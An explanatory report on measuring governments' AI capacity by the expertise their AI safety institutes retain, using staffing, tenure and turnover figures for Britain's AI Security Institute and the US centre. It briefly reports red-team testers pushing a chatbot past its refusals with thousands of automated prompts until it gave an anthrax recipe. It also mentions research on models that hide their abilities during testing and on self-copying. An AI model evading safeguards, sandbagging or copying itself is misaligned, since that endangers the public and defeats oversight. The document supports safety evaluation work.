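# Retained technical expertise as a measure of state AI capacity

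## Why governments want AI experts of their own

State AI capacity is a government's lasting ability to understand, test and oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Much of this ability comes from researchers and engineers on the public payroll who can examine a new model and tell a minister what it can do. Such people are scarce, and the companies that build the models can pay them far more than a government can. Retained technical expertise is the know-how a public body still has after some of its recruits have left. It is harder to measure than reports or budgets, but it may be a better guide to what a government will be able to do next year.

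Most of the evidence comes from two public bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart (the US centre) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

### The UK institute and the US centre

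The UK institute tests leading AI models before and after their release, researches ways to make them safer, and briefs ministers and allied governments. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes one such test. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot, in various ways, for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it declined. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute passes findings like these to the company that made the model, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

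The AI Safety Institute cannot stop the release of an AI system. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for release decisions.

The US centre has a similar job but leans more towards industry. When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Craig Burkhardt (2025), then NIST's acting director, described it in *NIST Announcements* as companies' main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. According to the research group SSTI, its tasks include writing guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems and making voluntary agreements with developers. The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed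 an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NIST's official page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, roughly $88 million. The US centre's funding for 2026 was about $10 million, according to The Star.

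It is unclear exactly how many people the UK institute employs. In the newest official figure, from October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said it had "over a hundred" technical experts (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The institute also reports more than 100 technical staff on its website, where it lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Yet the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026. Loose rounding is the most likely explanation. The imprecision matters here because "over a hundred" could mean 101 people or 160, so dozens of experts could leave without making the official figure false.

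The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The government announced the move in July 2026, in *Machinery of Government changes*, and the institute's page on GOV.UK, the government's central website, lists the new department. But at the end of November 2026, the institute's own site still named the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in an outdated footer below *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

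### Why companies' own accounts are not enough

When ministers set up the institute, most testing of the most advanced models happened inside the companies that had built them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that no one outside those companies, including governments, could verify the results. Developers had no common quality standard for these tests. Some of the most important tests, such as those on weapons, also required secret knowledge that only governments hold.

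The anthrax test shows why reading a company's report more carefully would not solve this. A tester who asks a chatbot a dangerous question and gets a refusal can truthfully report that the model refused, even though thousands of automated prompts might have produced the recipe. The result therefore depends on the model and on the tester's skill and persistence, and a reader who has never done this work has little basis for judging whether the company's testers tried hard enough. The founding paper calls one form of this problem the "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. A government with its own testers can repeat the test or attack the model in ways the company did not consider. Otherwise, it has to rely on the company or on outside testers whose findings it also cannot check.

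Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, argued from incentives that companies should not mark their own homework. That is also true, but even a perfectly honest company can miss things, so a ministry would want an independent check even if it trusted the company completely.

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* argued that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong for Britain, whose public institute tests models before release, though only with the companies' permission. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute,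 according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Expertise and access are therefore separate requirements for testing AI models, and each is of little use without the other. Staff measures cover only expertise.

### State capacity, and how researchers measured it through staff

State capacity is a government's lasting ability to carry out what it decides to do. Narayan illustrated this with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. In 1833 it began to build that capacity by creating a factory inspectorate, at first with just four inspectors for thousands of mills.

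State capacity is hard to judge by results, such as whether the mills became safer or the economy grew, because results depend on much besides the quality of officials. A researcher who defines a capable state as one with good results also cannot test whether capability produces them. One alternative is to look at how a government recruits, promotes and pays its staff, which an observer can establish without knowing the results.

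The economist James Rauch and the sociologist Peter Evans did this in *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (2000). They started from an idea of the German sociologist Max Weber, that a bureaucracy works well when it picks people on merit and offers them a predictable career. They asked experts on 35 developing countries about the core economic agencies of each, covering roughly 1970 to 1990. The questions fell into three groups:

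- **Merit recruitment:** what share of senior officials had entered through a formal examination, and how many of the others held university degrees.
- **Internal promotion and career stability:** how long officials typically stayed, how far they could expect to rise, and how commonly they moved back and forth between government and private firms.
- **Salaries:** how officials' pay compared with that of private managers with similar training and responsibilities.

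Rauch and Evans then compared the answers with ratings that firms advising international investors had given each bureaucracy on matters such as corruption and delay. After allowing for differences in national income, education and ethnic diversity, they found that merit recruitment was the strongest predictor of a good rating. Internal promotion and career stability came second, and they could not clearly establish that competitive salaries mattered. In a companion paper, *Bureaucracy and Growth* (1999), they found that countries whose agencies had more of these features also grew faster.

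This is decent evidence that staffing is related to what a state can do, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Thirty-five countries is a small sample, and the investors' advisers may have rated officials more highly in countries that were already doing well. The officials ran finance and trade ministries, where knowledge goes out of date more slowly than in AI research. The weak result for pay may also not apply to AI, because Rauch and Evans compared officials with ordinary private managers. Nothing in their data resembles a market in which, as The Star reported, many of the UK institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

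In the Weberian scheme, movement between government and private firms counts against a bureaucracy because it interrupts stable careers. The UK institute depends on that movement. Its leaders say they designed it like a startup inside government, and they have recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some staff describe their time in government as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Rauch and Evans would probably have scored the institute high on merit and low on career stability. Whether the low score would indicate a real weakness depends on what expertise the institute keeps when these staff leave.

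### Outputs and the ability to produce the next one

A capability is what allows an organisation to produce its next output, whether that is a report, a completed test or a piece of software. An organisation can have either one without the other, although people often treat a finished output as proof of capability.

Counting an institute's reports doesn't show whether the people who wrote them still work there. Suppose two institutes have each published ten equally good reports on the safety of AI models, but only the first still employs the people who wrote them. A company then offers both institutes a new model a week before release. Staff at the first remember which attacks worked last time and which alarming result turned out to be a fault in the test, and they know whom to call at the company. The second has its reports, and perhaps the code behind them, but nobody who can explain why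 the code does what it does.

The second institute still has some know-how in its written reports and more in its software. The UK institute has released several of its testing tools, including one called Inspect, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) records that governments, companies and academics now use them. A new team could start from these tools, but the next job is rarely a repeat of the last. In 2025 alone, the UK institute built a new benchmark for early signs that models can copy themselves, and experimented with ways to catch models that hide their abilities during testing. Somebody had to notice that the old tests no longer covered what the models could do, and a new team can't get that judgement from the old tests.

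In the same review, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, listed its outputs: tests of more than 30 advanced models, a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, and a first Frontier AI Trends Report based on two years of testing. He thought the trends in that report reinforced the case for having this capacity inside government. These outputs are good evidence that the institute had the capacity during the testing, but they don't establish how much of it remained by the time anyone read the report. Speed may be a better sign of capacity than volume. The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which would be hard to do without an experienced team already in place, though this is evidence only of the team it had in April 2026.

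Published work can also understate what an institute's staff do. The UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre still issues some guidance, including a draft on how to evaluate the help AI gives people attempting a task, on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027. A centre that stops publishing may have lost its experts, or it may have kept them and changed its audience, so one has to look at its staff to find out which.

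### Four measures of the people

Four measures describe the staff directly. Seniority is how much experience with advanced AI the current staff had when they joined. In its first months, the UK institute published this as a total number of years. Tenure is how long each person has worked at the institute. Departures are usually expressed as a turnover rate, the number of leavers in a year divided by the average number of staff that year. The pay gap is the difference between what a government post pays and what the same person could earn at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models. This gap gives some warning of future departures.

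All four treat a departure as a loss of expertise. That is correct when the state can no longer draw on what the person knows. But some experts take their knowledge to a place where it still serves the public, such as a regulator, a university or another government.

Jade Leung's case falls between the two. She helped to build the UK institute's technical research and served as its chief technology officer. At the end of September 2026 she gave up that full-time post, and her post as the prime minister's adviser on AI, for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A staff table would show that the institute had lost its chief technology officer, but ministers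 can still ask her what she thinks of a test result. They could not ask as freely if she had joined a frontier lab, because her employer would be one of the companies being tested.

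## Counting researchers and their years of experience

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to chair what became the UK institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher in frontier AI. He had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD that April to take the job.

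In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that its AI researchers had over 50 years of collective experience. "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI", Hogarth wrote, the team had increased it by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks, though the actual multiple was closer to 17. He was replying to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get AI right. Citing total years of experience was a reasonable reply, because the taskforce was too new to have results and a headcount would not have distinguished veteran researchers from new graduates.

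Seven weeks later, the team's total experience was given as 150 years. In the second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth recalled the measure as a promise that the team would hold itself accountable by tracking its total years of experience, though his wording in September had been conditional ("if"). He also announced that the taskforce had tripled the "capacity" of its research team. The numbers he gave support this only if capacity means years of experience.

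*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, February 2024) calls the researchers' total years of experience the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator). The total reached 168 years in January 2024, up from 150 in November 2023.

That seems to have been the last time the total years of experience appeared. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth gave a headcount of over 30 technical researchers but no total of years. He did not explain the change, but the headings "First, we built state capacity…" and "…and now we ship" suggest that the focus had moved from building the team to producing results. *Our First Year* (November 2024), by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that 16 models had been tested but gave no headcount, although Hogarth had set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year.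 Beaumont, reviewing 2025, praised his colleagues' direct experience of the frontier but did not quantify it.

| Date of figure | Cumulative years | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | over 50 | none given |
| October 2023 | 150 | none given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | none given | over 30 |
| June 2026 | none given | over 100 |

The June 2026 headcount of about 200 comes from *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advert for a new director, and covers the whole staff. A month earlier, the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees. The newspaper had probably counted only the technical half of the staff, which would explain the gap better than loose rounding.

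DSIT (2026) also mentions the institute's 100-odd technical staff in its annual report, but does not judge its own performance by them. The institute's work falls under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose one key indicator is the share of adults who report potentially harmful experiences online. Outside commentators Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited the institute with drawing top technical talent into government, as well as finding vulnerabilities and releasing tools.

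### Testing the sum

If a team has N members, and each has worked on advanced AI for some number of years e, the cumulative figure is

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N

E, the researchers' total years of experience, equals headcount multiplied by average experience. E can rise because there are more researchers or because they have more experience on average, and the total alone doesn't show which. For example, E is 30 for both ten people with three years each and three people with ten years each.

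| | Ten people, 3 years each | Three people, 10 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative years | 30 | 30 |
| Median experience | 3 | 10 |
| Years lost if one person leaves | 3 (10%) | 10 (33%) |
| Total a year later if nobody joins or leaves | 40 | 33 |
| Total if each year counts 30% less than the year after it | 21.9 | 9.7 |

The larger institute could test several models at once and would keep running if a researcher resigned. The smaller one might spot a badly designed test sooner, but it would struggle to staff two urgent jobs in the same week.

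The last row discounts older experience because knowledge goes out of date. A person's most recent year counts as 1, the year before as 0.7, the year before that as 0.49 and so on, so ten years come to about 3.2 and three years to about 2.2. Some discount seems right, because the systems change so fast. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. A tester who had last worked with models in 2023 would have a lot to relearn. The 30% rate is arbitrary, though, and so steep that it gives very little credit for the judgement people build up over a decade. But any discount breaks the tie in favour of the larger team, so the plain sum is generous to long careers.

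E also grows when nothing happens. Over any period,

change in E = years that recruits bring − years that leavers take + (staff × time elapsed)

The institute had 23 technical researchers at the start of 2024. In three months, 23 people gain 5.75 years of combined experience just by staying in the field, which is nearly a third of the reported 18-year rise. The remaining 12 or so years are the experience of recruits minus that of leavers. The institute could have hired people with 12 years of combined experience and lost no one, or hired people with 40 years and lost people with 28, replacing a good part of its senior staff.

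In the same report, Hogarth announced that two research leaders were stepping back: David Krueger, a Cambridge assistant professor who had helped to set up the taskforce, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whose recruitment he had announced only in October. Buckley (2024), in *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary for the trade body techUK, called Chowdhury's exit a "notable loss". Hogarth also announced the arrival of Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, with eight years in machine learning. If the January total already included Irving, he accounts for two-thirds of the 12 years, and all the other arrivals and departures added a net total of about four. Hogarth did not state whether it included him, or whether the earlier total had included Krueger and Chowdhury. The quarter may well have been a good one, since people had doubted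 that the government could recruit researchers like Irving, but the KPI would have looked just as healthy in a bad quarter.

After the period when Rajkumar was on his own, the institute published both a headcount and the total years of experience only for early 2024. Dividing 168 years by 23 people gives an average of 7.3 years each, which is suspiciously high. Irving, whom Hogarth introduced as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers, had eight. Someone with 7.3 years of experience in January 2024 would have started by the autumn of 2016, before Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which today's chatbots are based.

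Either the total covered more people than the 23, or "frontier AI experience" included years of machine learning research that had little to do with frontier models, or both. Rajkumar's three years presumably included time as a doctoral student, so PhD years seem to have counted. Hogarth never defined the term in his progress reports, and it gets harder to apply as the team's expertise broadens. For example, it isn't obvious how many years to count for Chris Summerfield, who became a research director at the same time as Irving. He is a professor of cognitive neuroscience who began working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

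Such a target could also distort hiring. An institute trying to maximise E would prefer a professor with 20 years in older branches of machine learning to a 27-year-old engineer who had spent the last three years training large models at a company. There is no sign that Hogarth hired this way. He put the KPI under the heading "Talent density is key", and density is closer to an average than to a total. If the institute had hired another 30 people in February 2024, each with two years' experience, E would have risen from 168 to 228 while the average fell from 7.3 years to 4.3.

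### Who belongs in the count

Many of the people around the early taskforce also had jobs elsewhere. Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. Chowdhury was still running her own organisation, Humane Intelligence. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang were to join on secondment, working there temporarily while keeping their jobs at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had founded.

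The three-year baseline was stricter than this. In the October report, Hogarth described Rajkumar as the only frontier AI researcher the department had employed *full time*, while the 150 years covered "the team". If that team included part-time professors and secondees, some of the growth from 3 to 150 years came from a looser rule about who counts.

The easiest correction is for part-time staff, and it multiplies each person's years of experience by the fraction of a full week they work. A professor with 15 years of experience who works two days a week then adds 6 years to the total. This correction is rough. A senior academic who reads the design of every test may contribute more than two-fifths of a full-time post, but less when a company allows a week to test a model and the academic is teaching for most of it.

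The expertise of partner organisations is harder to count. The taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October 2023, and the institute had over 20 by February 2024. They included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trail of Bits, a security consultancy. In October Hogarth credited "our research team and partners" with hundreds of papers at top conferences, and one of the three recent pieces he linked to was on the Collective Intelligence Project's website. The government can draw on such partners while an agreement lasts but can't direct them afterwards, and some of them also work with the companies whose models the institute tests. Their expertise is worth reporting, but separately from that of staff.

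Employees may be temporary too. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute came to hire some specialists without the open competition that civil service jobs normally require. Leading AI researchers expected to start work about a week after applying. From 2024 the Commission, which regulates these appointments, let the institute recruit a small number of people this way, within agreed limits on the type of role and the interview process, and later allowed it more. Such exceptions exist to give departments highly specialist skills "for a fixed period". An expert with ten years of experience and a two-year contract would add ten years to E immediately, though the government has secured only two years of work. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, so outsiders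 can see some of these appointments.

The count also depends on whether it includes advisers such as Jade Leung, the former chief technology officer who is now vice-chair. It was already debatable whether her experience was technical, since she came to the taskforce from OpenAI's governance team and had written her doctoral thesis on the governance of AI. A broad rule that counts everyone a minister can consult would include Leung and the institute's advisory board, whose best-known member, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, would add decades of experience on his own. A strict rule that counts only people the institute can immediately assign to a new model would exclude Leung, the board and every partner.

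The strict rule measures state capacity better because it counts the work a government can do without relying on others' goodwill. It undervalues advice, but an institute could address that by publishing the strict figure first and listing part-time staff, secondees, advisers and partners separately below it.

### Better measures of seniority

The AI Security Institute now indicates how senior its staff are mostly by naming past employers. On its website, it lists the companies and universities where its leaders once ran teams, and adds that its technical staff have experience from leading industry, academic and non-profit labs. Readers learn something about a handful of leaders but very little about the other hundred staff.

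The easiest improvement would be to publish how many technical staff have under two years of experience, two to five, five to ten, and more than ten. This would distinguish three people with ten years each from ten people with three, and show whether the institute has five senior staff or fifty. Such bands might have identified individuals when there were 23 researchers, but they shouldn't with over 100.

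Years of experience are still only a proxy for what someone has done. For an institute that examines frontier models, the relevant experience is having trained or tested one. Training and testing experience should be counted separately because people acquire them in different places. In a commentary on the 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, UNU (the United Nations University) noted that over 90% of notable models in 2025 came from industry. Companies have also stopped disclosing the training code, dataset sizes and training time of several of their largest systems. Outside researchers can no longer read how those systems were trained, so a government that wants this knowledge mostly has to hire people from companies. The UK institute's staff can gain testing experience on the job, and a junior researcher who has worked on a few of its tests has experience that few people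 anywhere can match.

Collecting the data would take little work. In an advert for a research post, the AI Security Institute listed knowledge of frontier model architecture, frontier model training and model evaluations as separate selection criteria. Its interviewers therefore already assess each of these, and the institute would only need to tally the results anonymously. The measure's weak point is the word "trained", because large teams work on a frontier model, and someone who spent two years cleaning its data could claim to have trained it without knowing much about how it behaves.

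Neither the distribution nor the two shares would reveal a gap in a particular skill. To find one, an institute can list the jobs it must be able to do, count the people who can do each, and look at the smallest count. Programmers call this the "bus factor", the number of colleagues a bus would have to hit before a project stalls. Suppose an institute has 20 researchers with five years' experience each. Twelve can test for cyber attacks, seven work on whether models behave as intended, and one can test whether models help with biological weapons. If that last researcher resigns, E falls from 100 to 95, and the institute can no longer test for help with biological weapons.

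Job adverts are a poor guide to how many people have each skill. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings, including an engineering lead for its work on how AI influences people and a senior software engineer for its chemical and biological team. At least four of the eight were open invitations to express interest. A team may also be advertising because somebody left or because it is growing. The institute's managers know the reason, and although they would be unwise to announce that nobody was left to test for biological weapons, they could publish the number of critical skills that fewer than three staff have, without naming the skills.

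If a minister could have only one of these measures, it should probably be cover, because it shows what the institute would have to stop doing after the next resignation. But cover doesn't distinguish a competent tester from a brilliant one, so it should be reported alongside the distribution.

### The companies and the supply of new researchers

The institute's January 2024 total of 168 years is small compared with a company's. A frontier lab with 1,000 technical staff would gain 1,000 years of experience every year without hiring anybody, adding the institute's entire total about every two months. An examiner doesn't need to match the firm it examines, because checking a model takes far fewer people than building one. Four people were enough for the anthrax test. The comparison matters more for future recruitment, because people who know how the newest systems work are accumulating mainly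 inside the companies.

Governments could instead recruit researchers at the start of their careers, but few researchers join government at that stage. *Education* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports survey results for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. In 2024, 62.75% went into industry, 31.59% into academia and 1.96% into government.

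The government share of new AI PhDs in North America has nearly tripled from its low of 0.7% in 2021, but the number of people is still tiny, at about two in 2021 and nine in 2024. These counts come from subtracting Stanford HAI's figures for industry and academia from its total. The same subtraction gives about eight for 2014, when the graduating class was less than a third of the size, so governments now take roughly as many new PhDs as they did a decade ago. Almost all the recent growth went to universities, which took 79 in 2022 and 145 in 2024, while industry's intake rose only from 280 to 288.

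In these figures, "government" means any government employer, so the nine may not include anyone who tests frontier models. The survey also defines an AI PhD narrowly. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI uses a broader list of subjects related to AI software and counts about 6,000 doctorates in the United States alone in 2024. The number of those graduates who joined a government is unknown and could be much higher than nine.

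New PhDs are also a poor proxy for the UK institute's recruitment. Rajkumar had not finished his doctorate when he joined, and Irving came mid-career from a company, so a British version of the survey would have missed both. The survey is better evidence about the longer term. A new PhD hired today adds only a few years to E, but could be one of the institute's senior testers in 2036. If only a few new PhDs start out in government each year, nearly every senior expert the institute wants by then will have to come from a company or a university.

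## Measuring how long experts stay

If governments must hire nearly all their senior AI experts from companies and universities, how much expertise they have in a few years will depend largely on how long those people stay. The common statistics on length of service measure different things, and the most familiar one, the average tenure of current staff, is badly misleading for an institute only a few years old.

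### Turnover, retention and tenure

The turnover rate is the quickest to calculate:

turnover rate = leavers during the year ÷ average number of staff that year

An institute that begins the year with 90 researchers, ends it with 110 and loses 20 in between has a turnover rate of 20%, which is the 20 departures divided by the average headcount of 100. The rate doesn't depend on which researchers leave, so it would be 20% whether those 20 were the entire founding team or recruits who had lasted three months.

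Cohort retention follows one group of recruits instead:

retention after t years = members of the group still in post ÷ original size of the group

If 40 researchers joined in 2024 and 28 of them remain two years later, two-year retention is 70%, no matter how many people were hired after 2024.

A survival curve plots the percentage of recruits who remain against length of service. It starts at 100% and falls as they leave, and its shape gives some clue to why. A steady slope would fit people leaving whenever a good offer arrives, while a sudden drop at 24 months probably means that two-year contracts ran out. The curve crosses 50% at the median length of stay, when half the recruits have left.

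Retention is hard to measure at a growing institute because most of its recruits arrived recently and nobody knows yet how long they will stay. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, calculates the share of people beginning each year of service who complete it, then multiplies the shares together. Suppose 60 people joined two years ago and 40 joined one year ago. Ten of the 100 left during their first year, six of them from the older group, so 90% completed it. Of the 54 who went on to a second year, 18 left during it, so two-thirds completed it. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate that 60% of recruits stay at least two years.

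two-year survival = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 18/54) = 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.60

Counting the 72 of 100 recruits who were still there would overstate two-year retention, because 36 of them had not yet faced a second year. The method assumes that these 36 will leave at the same rate in their second year as earlier recruits did, which could easily be wrong if companies have since doubled their offers.

Median tenure is the middle length of service among current staff. A personnel office can calculate it from payroll records. However, it leaves out everyone who has left, and it counts only the time current staff have served so far.

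### Why tenure misleads in a young institute

Nobody can have served longer than the institute has existed. Hogarth arrived to set up the British taskforce in June 2023, so by November 2025 even its first recruits had served only about 2.4 years.

Each wave of hiring also lowers the average length of service. The UK institute had 23 technical researchers at the start of 2024 and over 30 that May. By August 2025 it had a technical team of 100, according to its job advert *Research Director* (AI Security Institute, 2025). If nobody had left and recruits had arrived at a steady rate between each of these dates, the average researcher in August 2025 would have had about one year of service. If the institute had instead stopped hiring in January 2024 and kept its 23 researchers, they would have averaged nearly two years, and the institute would have looked more experienced with less than a quarter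 of the technical staff.

### Two institutes with the same totals

Headcount and cumulative years of experience can miss how long researchers stay. In an invented example, institutes A and B each start with 100 newly hired researchers, who have five years of experience each. Nobody leaves A. At the end of every year, B loses a quarter of its longer-serving staff and a quarter of its newer staff, and immediately hires replacements with the same total experience as those who left.

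After three years, both institutes have 100 researchers and 800 cumulative years of experience. All of A's staff have been there for three years. B's staff look like this:

| When they joined B | Number still there | Completed service |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 42 | 3 years |
| End of year 1 | 14 | 2 years |
| End of year 2 | 19 | 1 year |
| End of year 3 | 25 | none |

The 42 comes from 100 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75. Average completed service at B is

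(42 × 3 + 14 × 2 + 19 × 1 + 25 × 0) ÷ 100 = 1.73 years

So B has the same number of people with the same total experience, but only 42 of them were there for the first year's tests. The other 58 gained some or all of their experience elsewhere.

B's turnover rate alone would not show this. Suppose that in years two and three the only people who left were the previous year's replacements, so the same 25 posts kept changing hands. Turnover would still be 25% a year, but 75 of the original researchers would remain and average service would be 2.25 years. Turnover confined to 25 posts is a much smaller problem than losses throughout the institute, and only cohort retention distinguishes the two.

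B's average tenure also rises even though retention doesn't improve. It is 0.75 years at the end of the first year, 1.3 at the end of the second, 1.7 at the end of the third and 2.8 after a decade, approaching a ceiling of three years. B's director could therefore truthfully report rising tenure every year while a quarter of the staff left annually.

### Know-how that goes out of date

Long service helps only if what people learned along the way still applies. One can treat an institute's know-how as a stock that drains and refills:

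know-how this year = (1 − d) × last year's know-how + new learning

Here d is the depreciation rate, the share of know-how lost each year. This loss, called organisational forgetting, happens when people leave, skills go unused or methods become obsolete. If the institute learns the same amount every year, its stock eventually settles at annual learning divided by d, the level at which learning replaces the losses. An institute that learns 30 units a year ends up with 300 units if d is 10%, but 100 if d is 30%.

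Departures and obsolescence both raise d. Suppose B's leavers take a quarter of its know-how each year, and 30% of the rest goes out of date. B then keeps 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5% of its stock, so its d is 47.5%. A loses nothing through departures, so its d is 30%. The table below repeats this calculation for three hypothetical rates of obsolescence, with both institutes learning 30 units a year.

| Know-how going out of date each year | A's eventual stock | B's eventual stock | B's shortfall |
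|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 92 | 69% |
| 30% | 100 | 63 | 37% |
| 60% | 50 | 43 | 14% |

The faster the field moves, the less A gains by keeping everybody, because most of what its veterans know would have gone out of date anyway. The argument that AI changes too quickly for long service to matter is therefore partly right, but both institutes do badly in the bottom row.

There is good reason to think AI belongs in the lower half of the table. The UK institute found that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. At that rate, the tasks become eight times longer over a 24-month contract. In 2025, for the first time, a model completed an expert-level cyber task, which could require ten years of human experience. An exercise that separated strong models from weak ones in a tester's first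 month might be trivial for all of them by the end of the contract.

Some of a tester's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. A trick for getting past one chatbot's safeguards may be worthless once the company blocks it, but knowing how to design a fair comparison, or how to recognise a result that is too good to be true, should last for years. A single d is therefore a simplification, and tenure is probably a better guide to an institute's judgement than to its command of current techniques.

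The table also assumes that A and B learn equally fast. B's recruits might bring frontier-lab methods that nobody at A has heard of, but B's remaining staff spend part of each year training them. To match A in the middle row, B would have to learn 47.5 units a year instead of 30, and an increase of nearly 60% is a lot to expect from replacing a quarter of the staff.

Staff who stay also need something new to learn from. The UK institute's testers keep their knowledge current partly by working on each new model. If several companies withheld their models for a year, the testers' tenure would rise by a year while their knowledge of frontier models became outdated.

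### Departmental figures for Britain

The UK institute does not seem to have published how many staff have left, its turnover rate, its retention of any cohort or its median tenure. The nearest official figures cover all of DSIT, the institute's former department, and come from DSIT's *Accountability report* (2025) and the following year's annual report.

| Financial year | Departmental turnover | Left the Civil Service | Civil Service benchmark |
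|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 13.8% | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| 2024–25 | 13.6% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| 2025–26 | 12.8% | 6.3% | none given |

DSIT has defined "departmental turnover" in two incompatible ways. In its 2025 report, the term covered only people who left the department but stayed in the Civil Service, while in its 2026 report it covered everyone who left the department. Both reports give the 2024–25 figure as 13.6%. Under the earlier definition, total departures that year were 19.9%, because another 6.3% left the Civil Service altogether. Under the later definition, total departures were 13.6%. DSIT's headcount averaged about 2,200 that year, so the difference is roughly 140 people. The later definition is probably correct, since it matches the plain meaning of the label, but DSIT did not explain the change.

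Senior officials seem to leave faster than other staff. DSIT recorded 21 exits from the Senior Civil Service, the top grades of officials, in 2025–26. It had 176 senior civil servants at the start of that year and 208 at the end, so the exit rate was about 11%, compared with 6.3% for staff leaving the Civil Service as a whole. Because the senior group is so small, a few retirements could account for much of the gap.

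A raw count of leavers is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, reproduces an undated answer in which DSIT said 148 employees had left since its records began. DSIT employed 2,069 people in March 2024, so annual turnover was about 7% if the 148 left over a full year and about 14% if they left over six months.

None of these figures could reveal heavy losses of technical staff at the institute. DSIT's core headcount averaged about 3,000 in 2025–26, and the institute had about 100 technical staff. If half of them had left instead of a tenth, the departmental rate would have risen by just 1.3 percentage points, compared with a change of 0.8 points between the last two years. DSIT's future figures will probably not cover the institute at all.

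Even a count of the institute's own leavers would need a clear denominator. The AI Safety Institute's undated recruitment page *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* put its total staff at around 250. Ten departures would be about 4% of that total but 10% of the 100 technical staff. If all ten leavers were researchers, the 10% figure would be the relevant one.

### Contracts with an end date

The institute's contracts are better evidence about length of stay than the departmental averages. DSIT offered engineers a fixed term of 18 to 24 months in *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024). A contract that began on those terms in early 2025 would end between the summer of 2026 and early 2027. Applicants for the research director post advertised in August 2025 were asked to join for at least 12 months.

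The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments the institute made without open competition, notified between April and October 2025. All are temporary and approved for 24 months. They include the head of testing, the head of alignment (research into whether models behave as intended) and the chief information security officer. The true number may be higher, because the list leaves out lower pay bands and anyone whose name the Commission withheld for confidentiality.

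If the 24 months run from about the date of notification, the first of these approvals expire around April 2027 and the last around October. Some of the 15 may stay on under new terms, but the institute could lose its heads of testing and alignment within days of each other, even if neither decides to quit.

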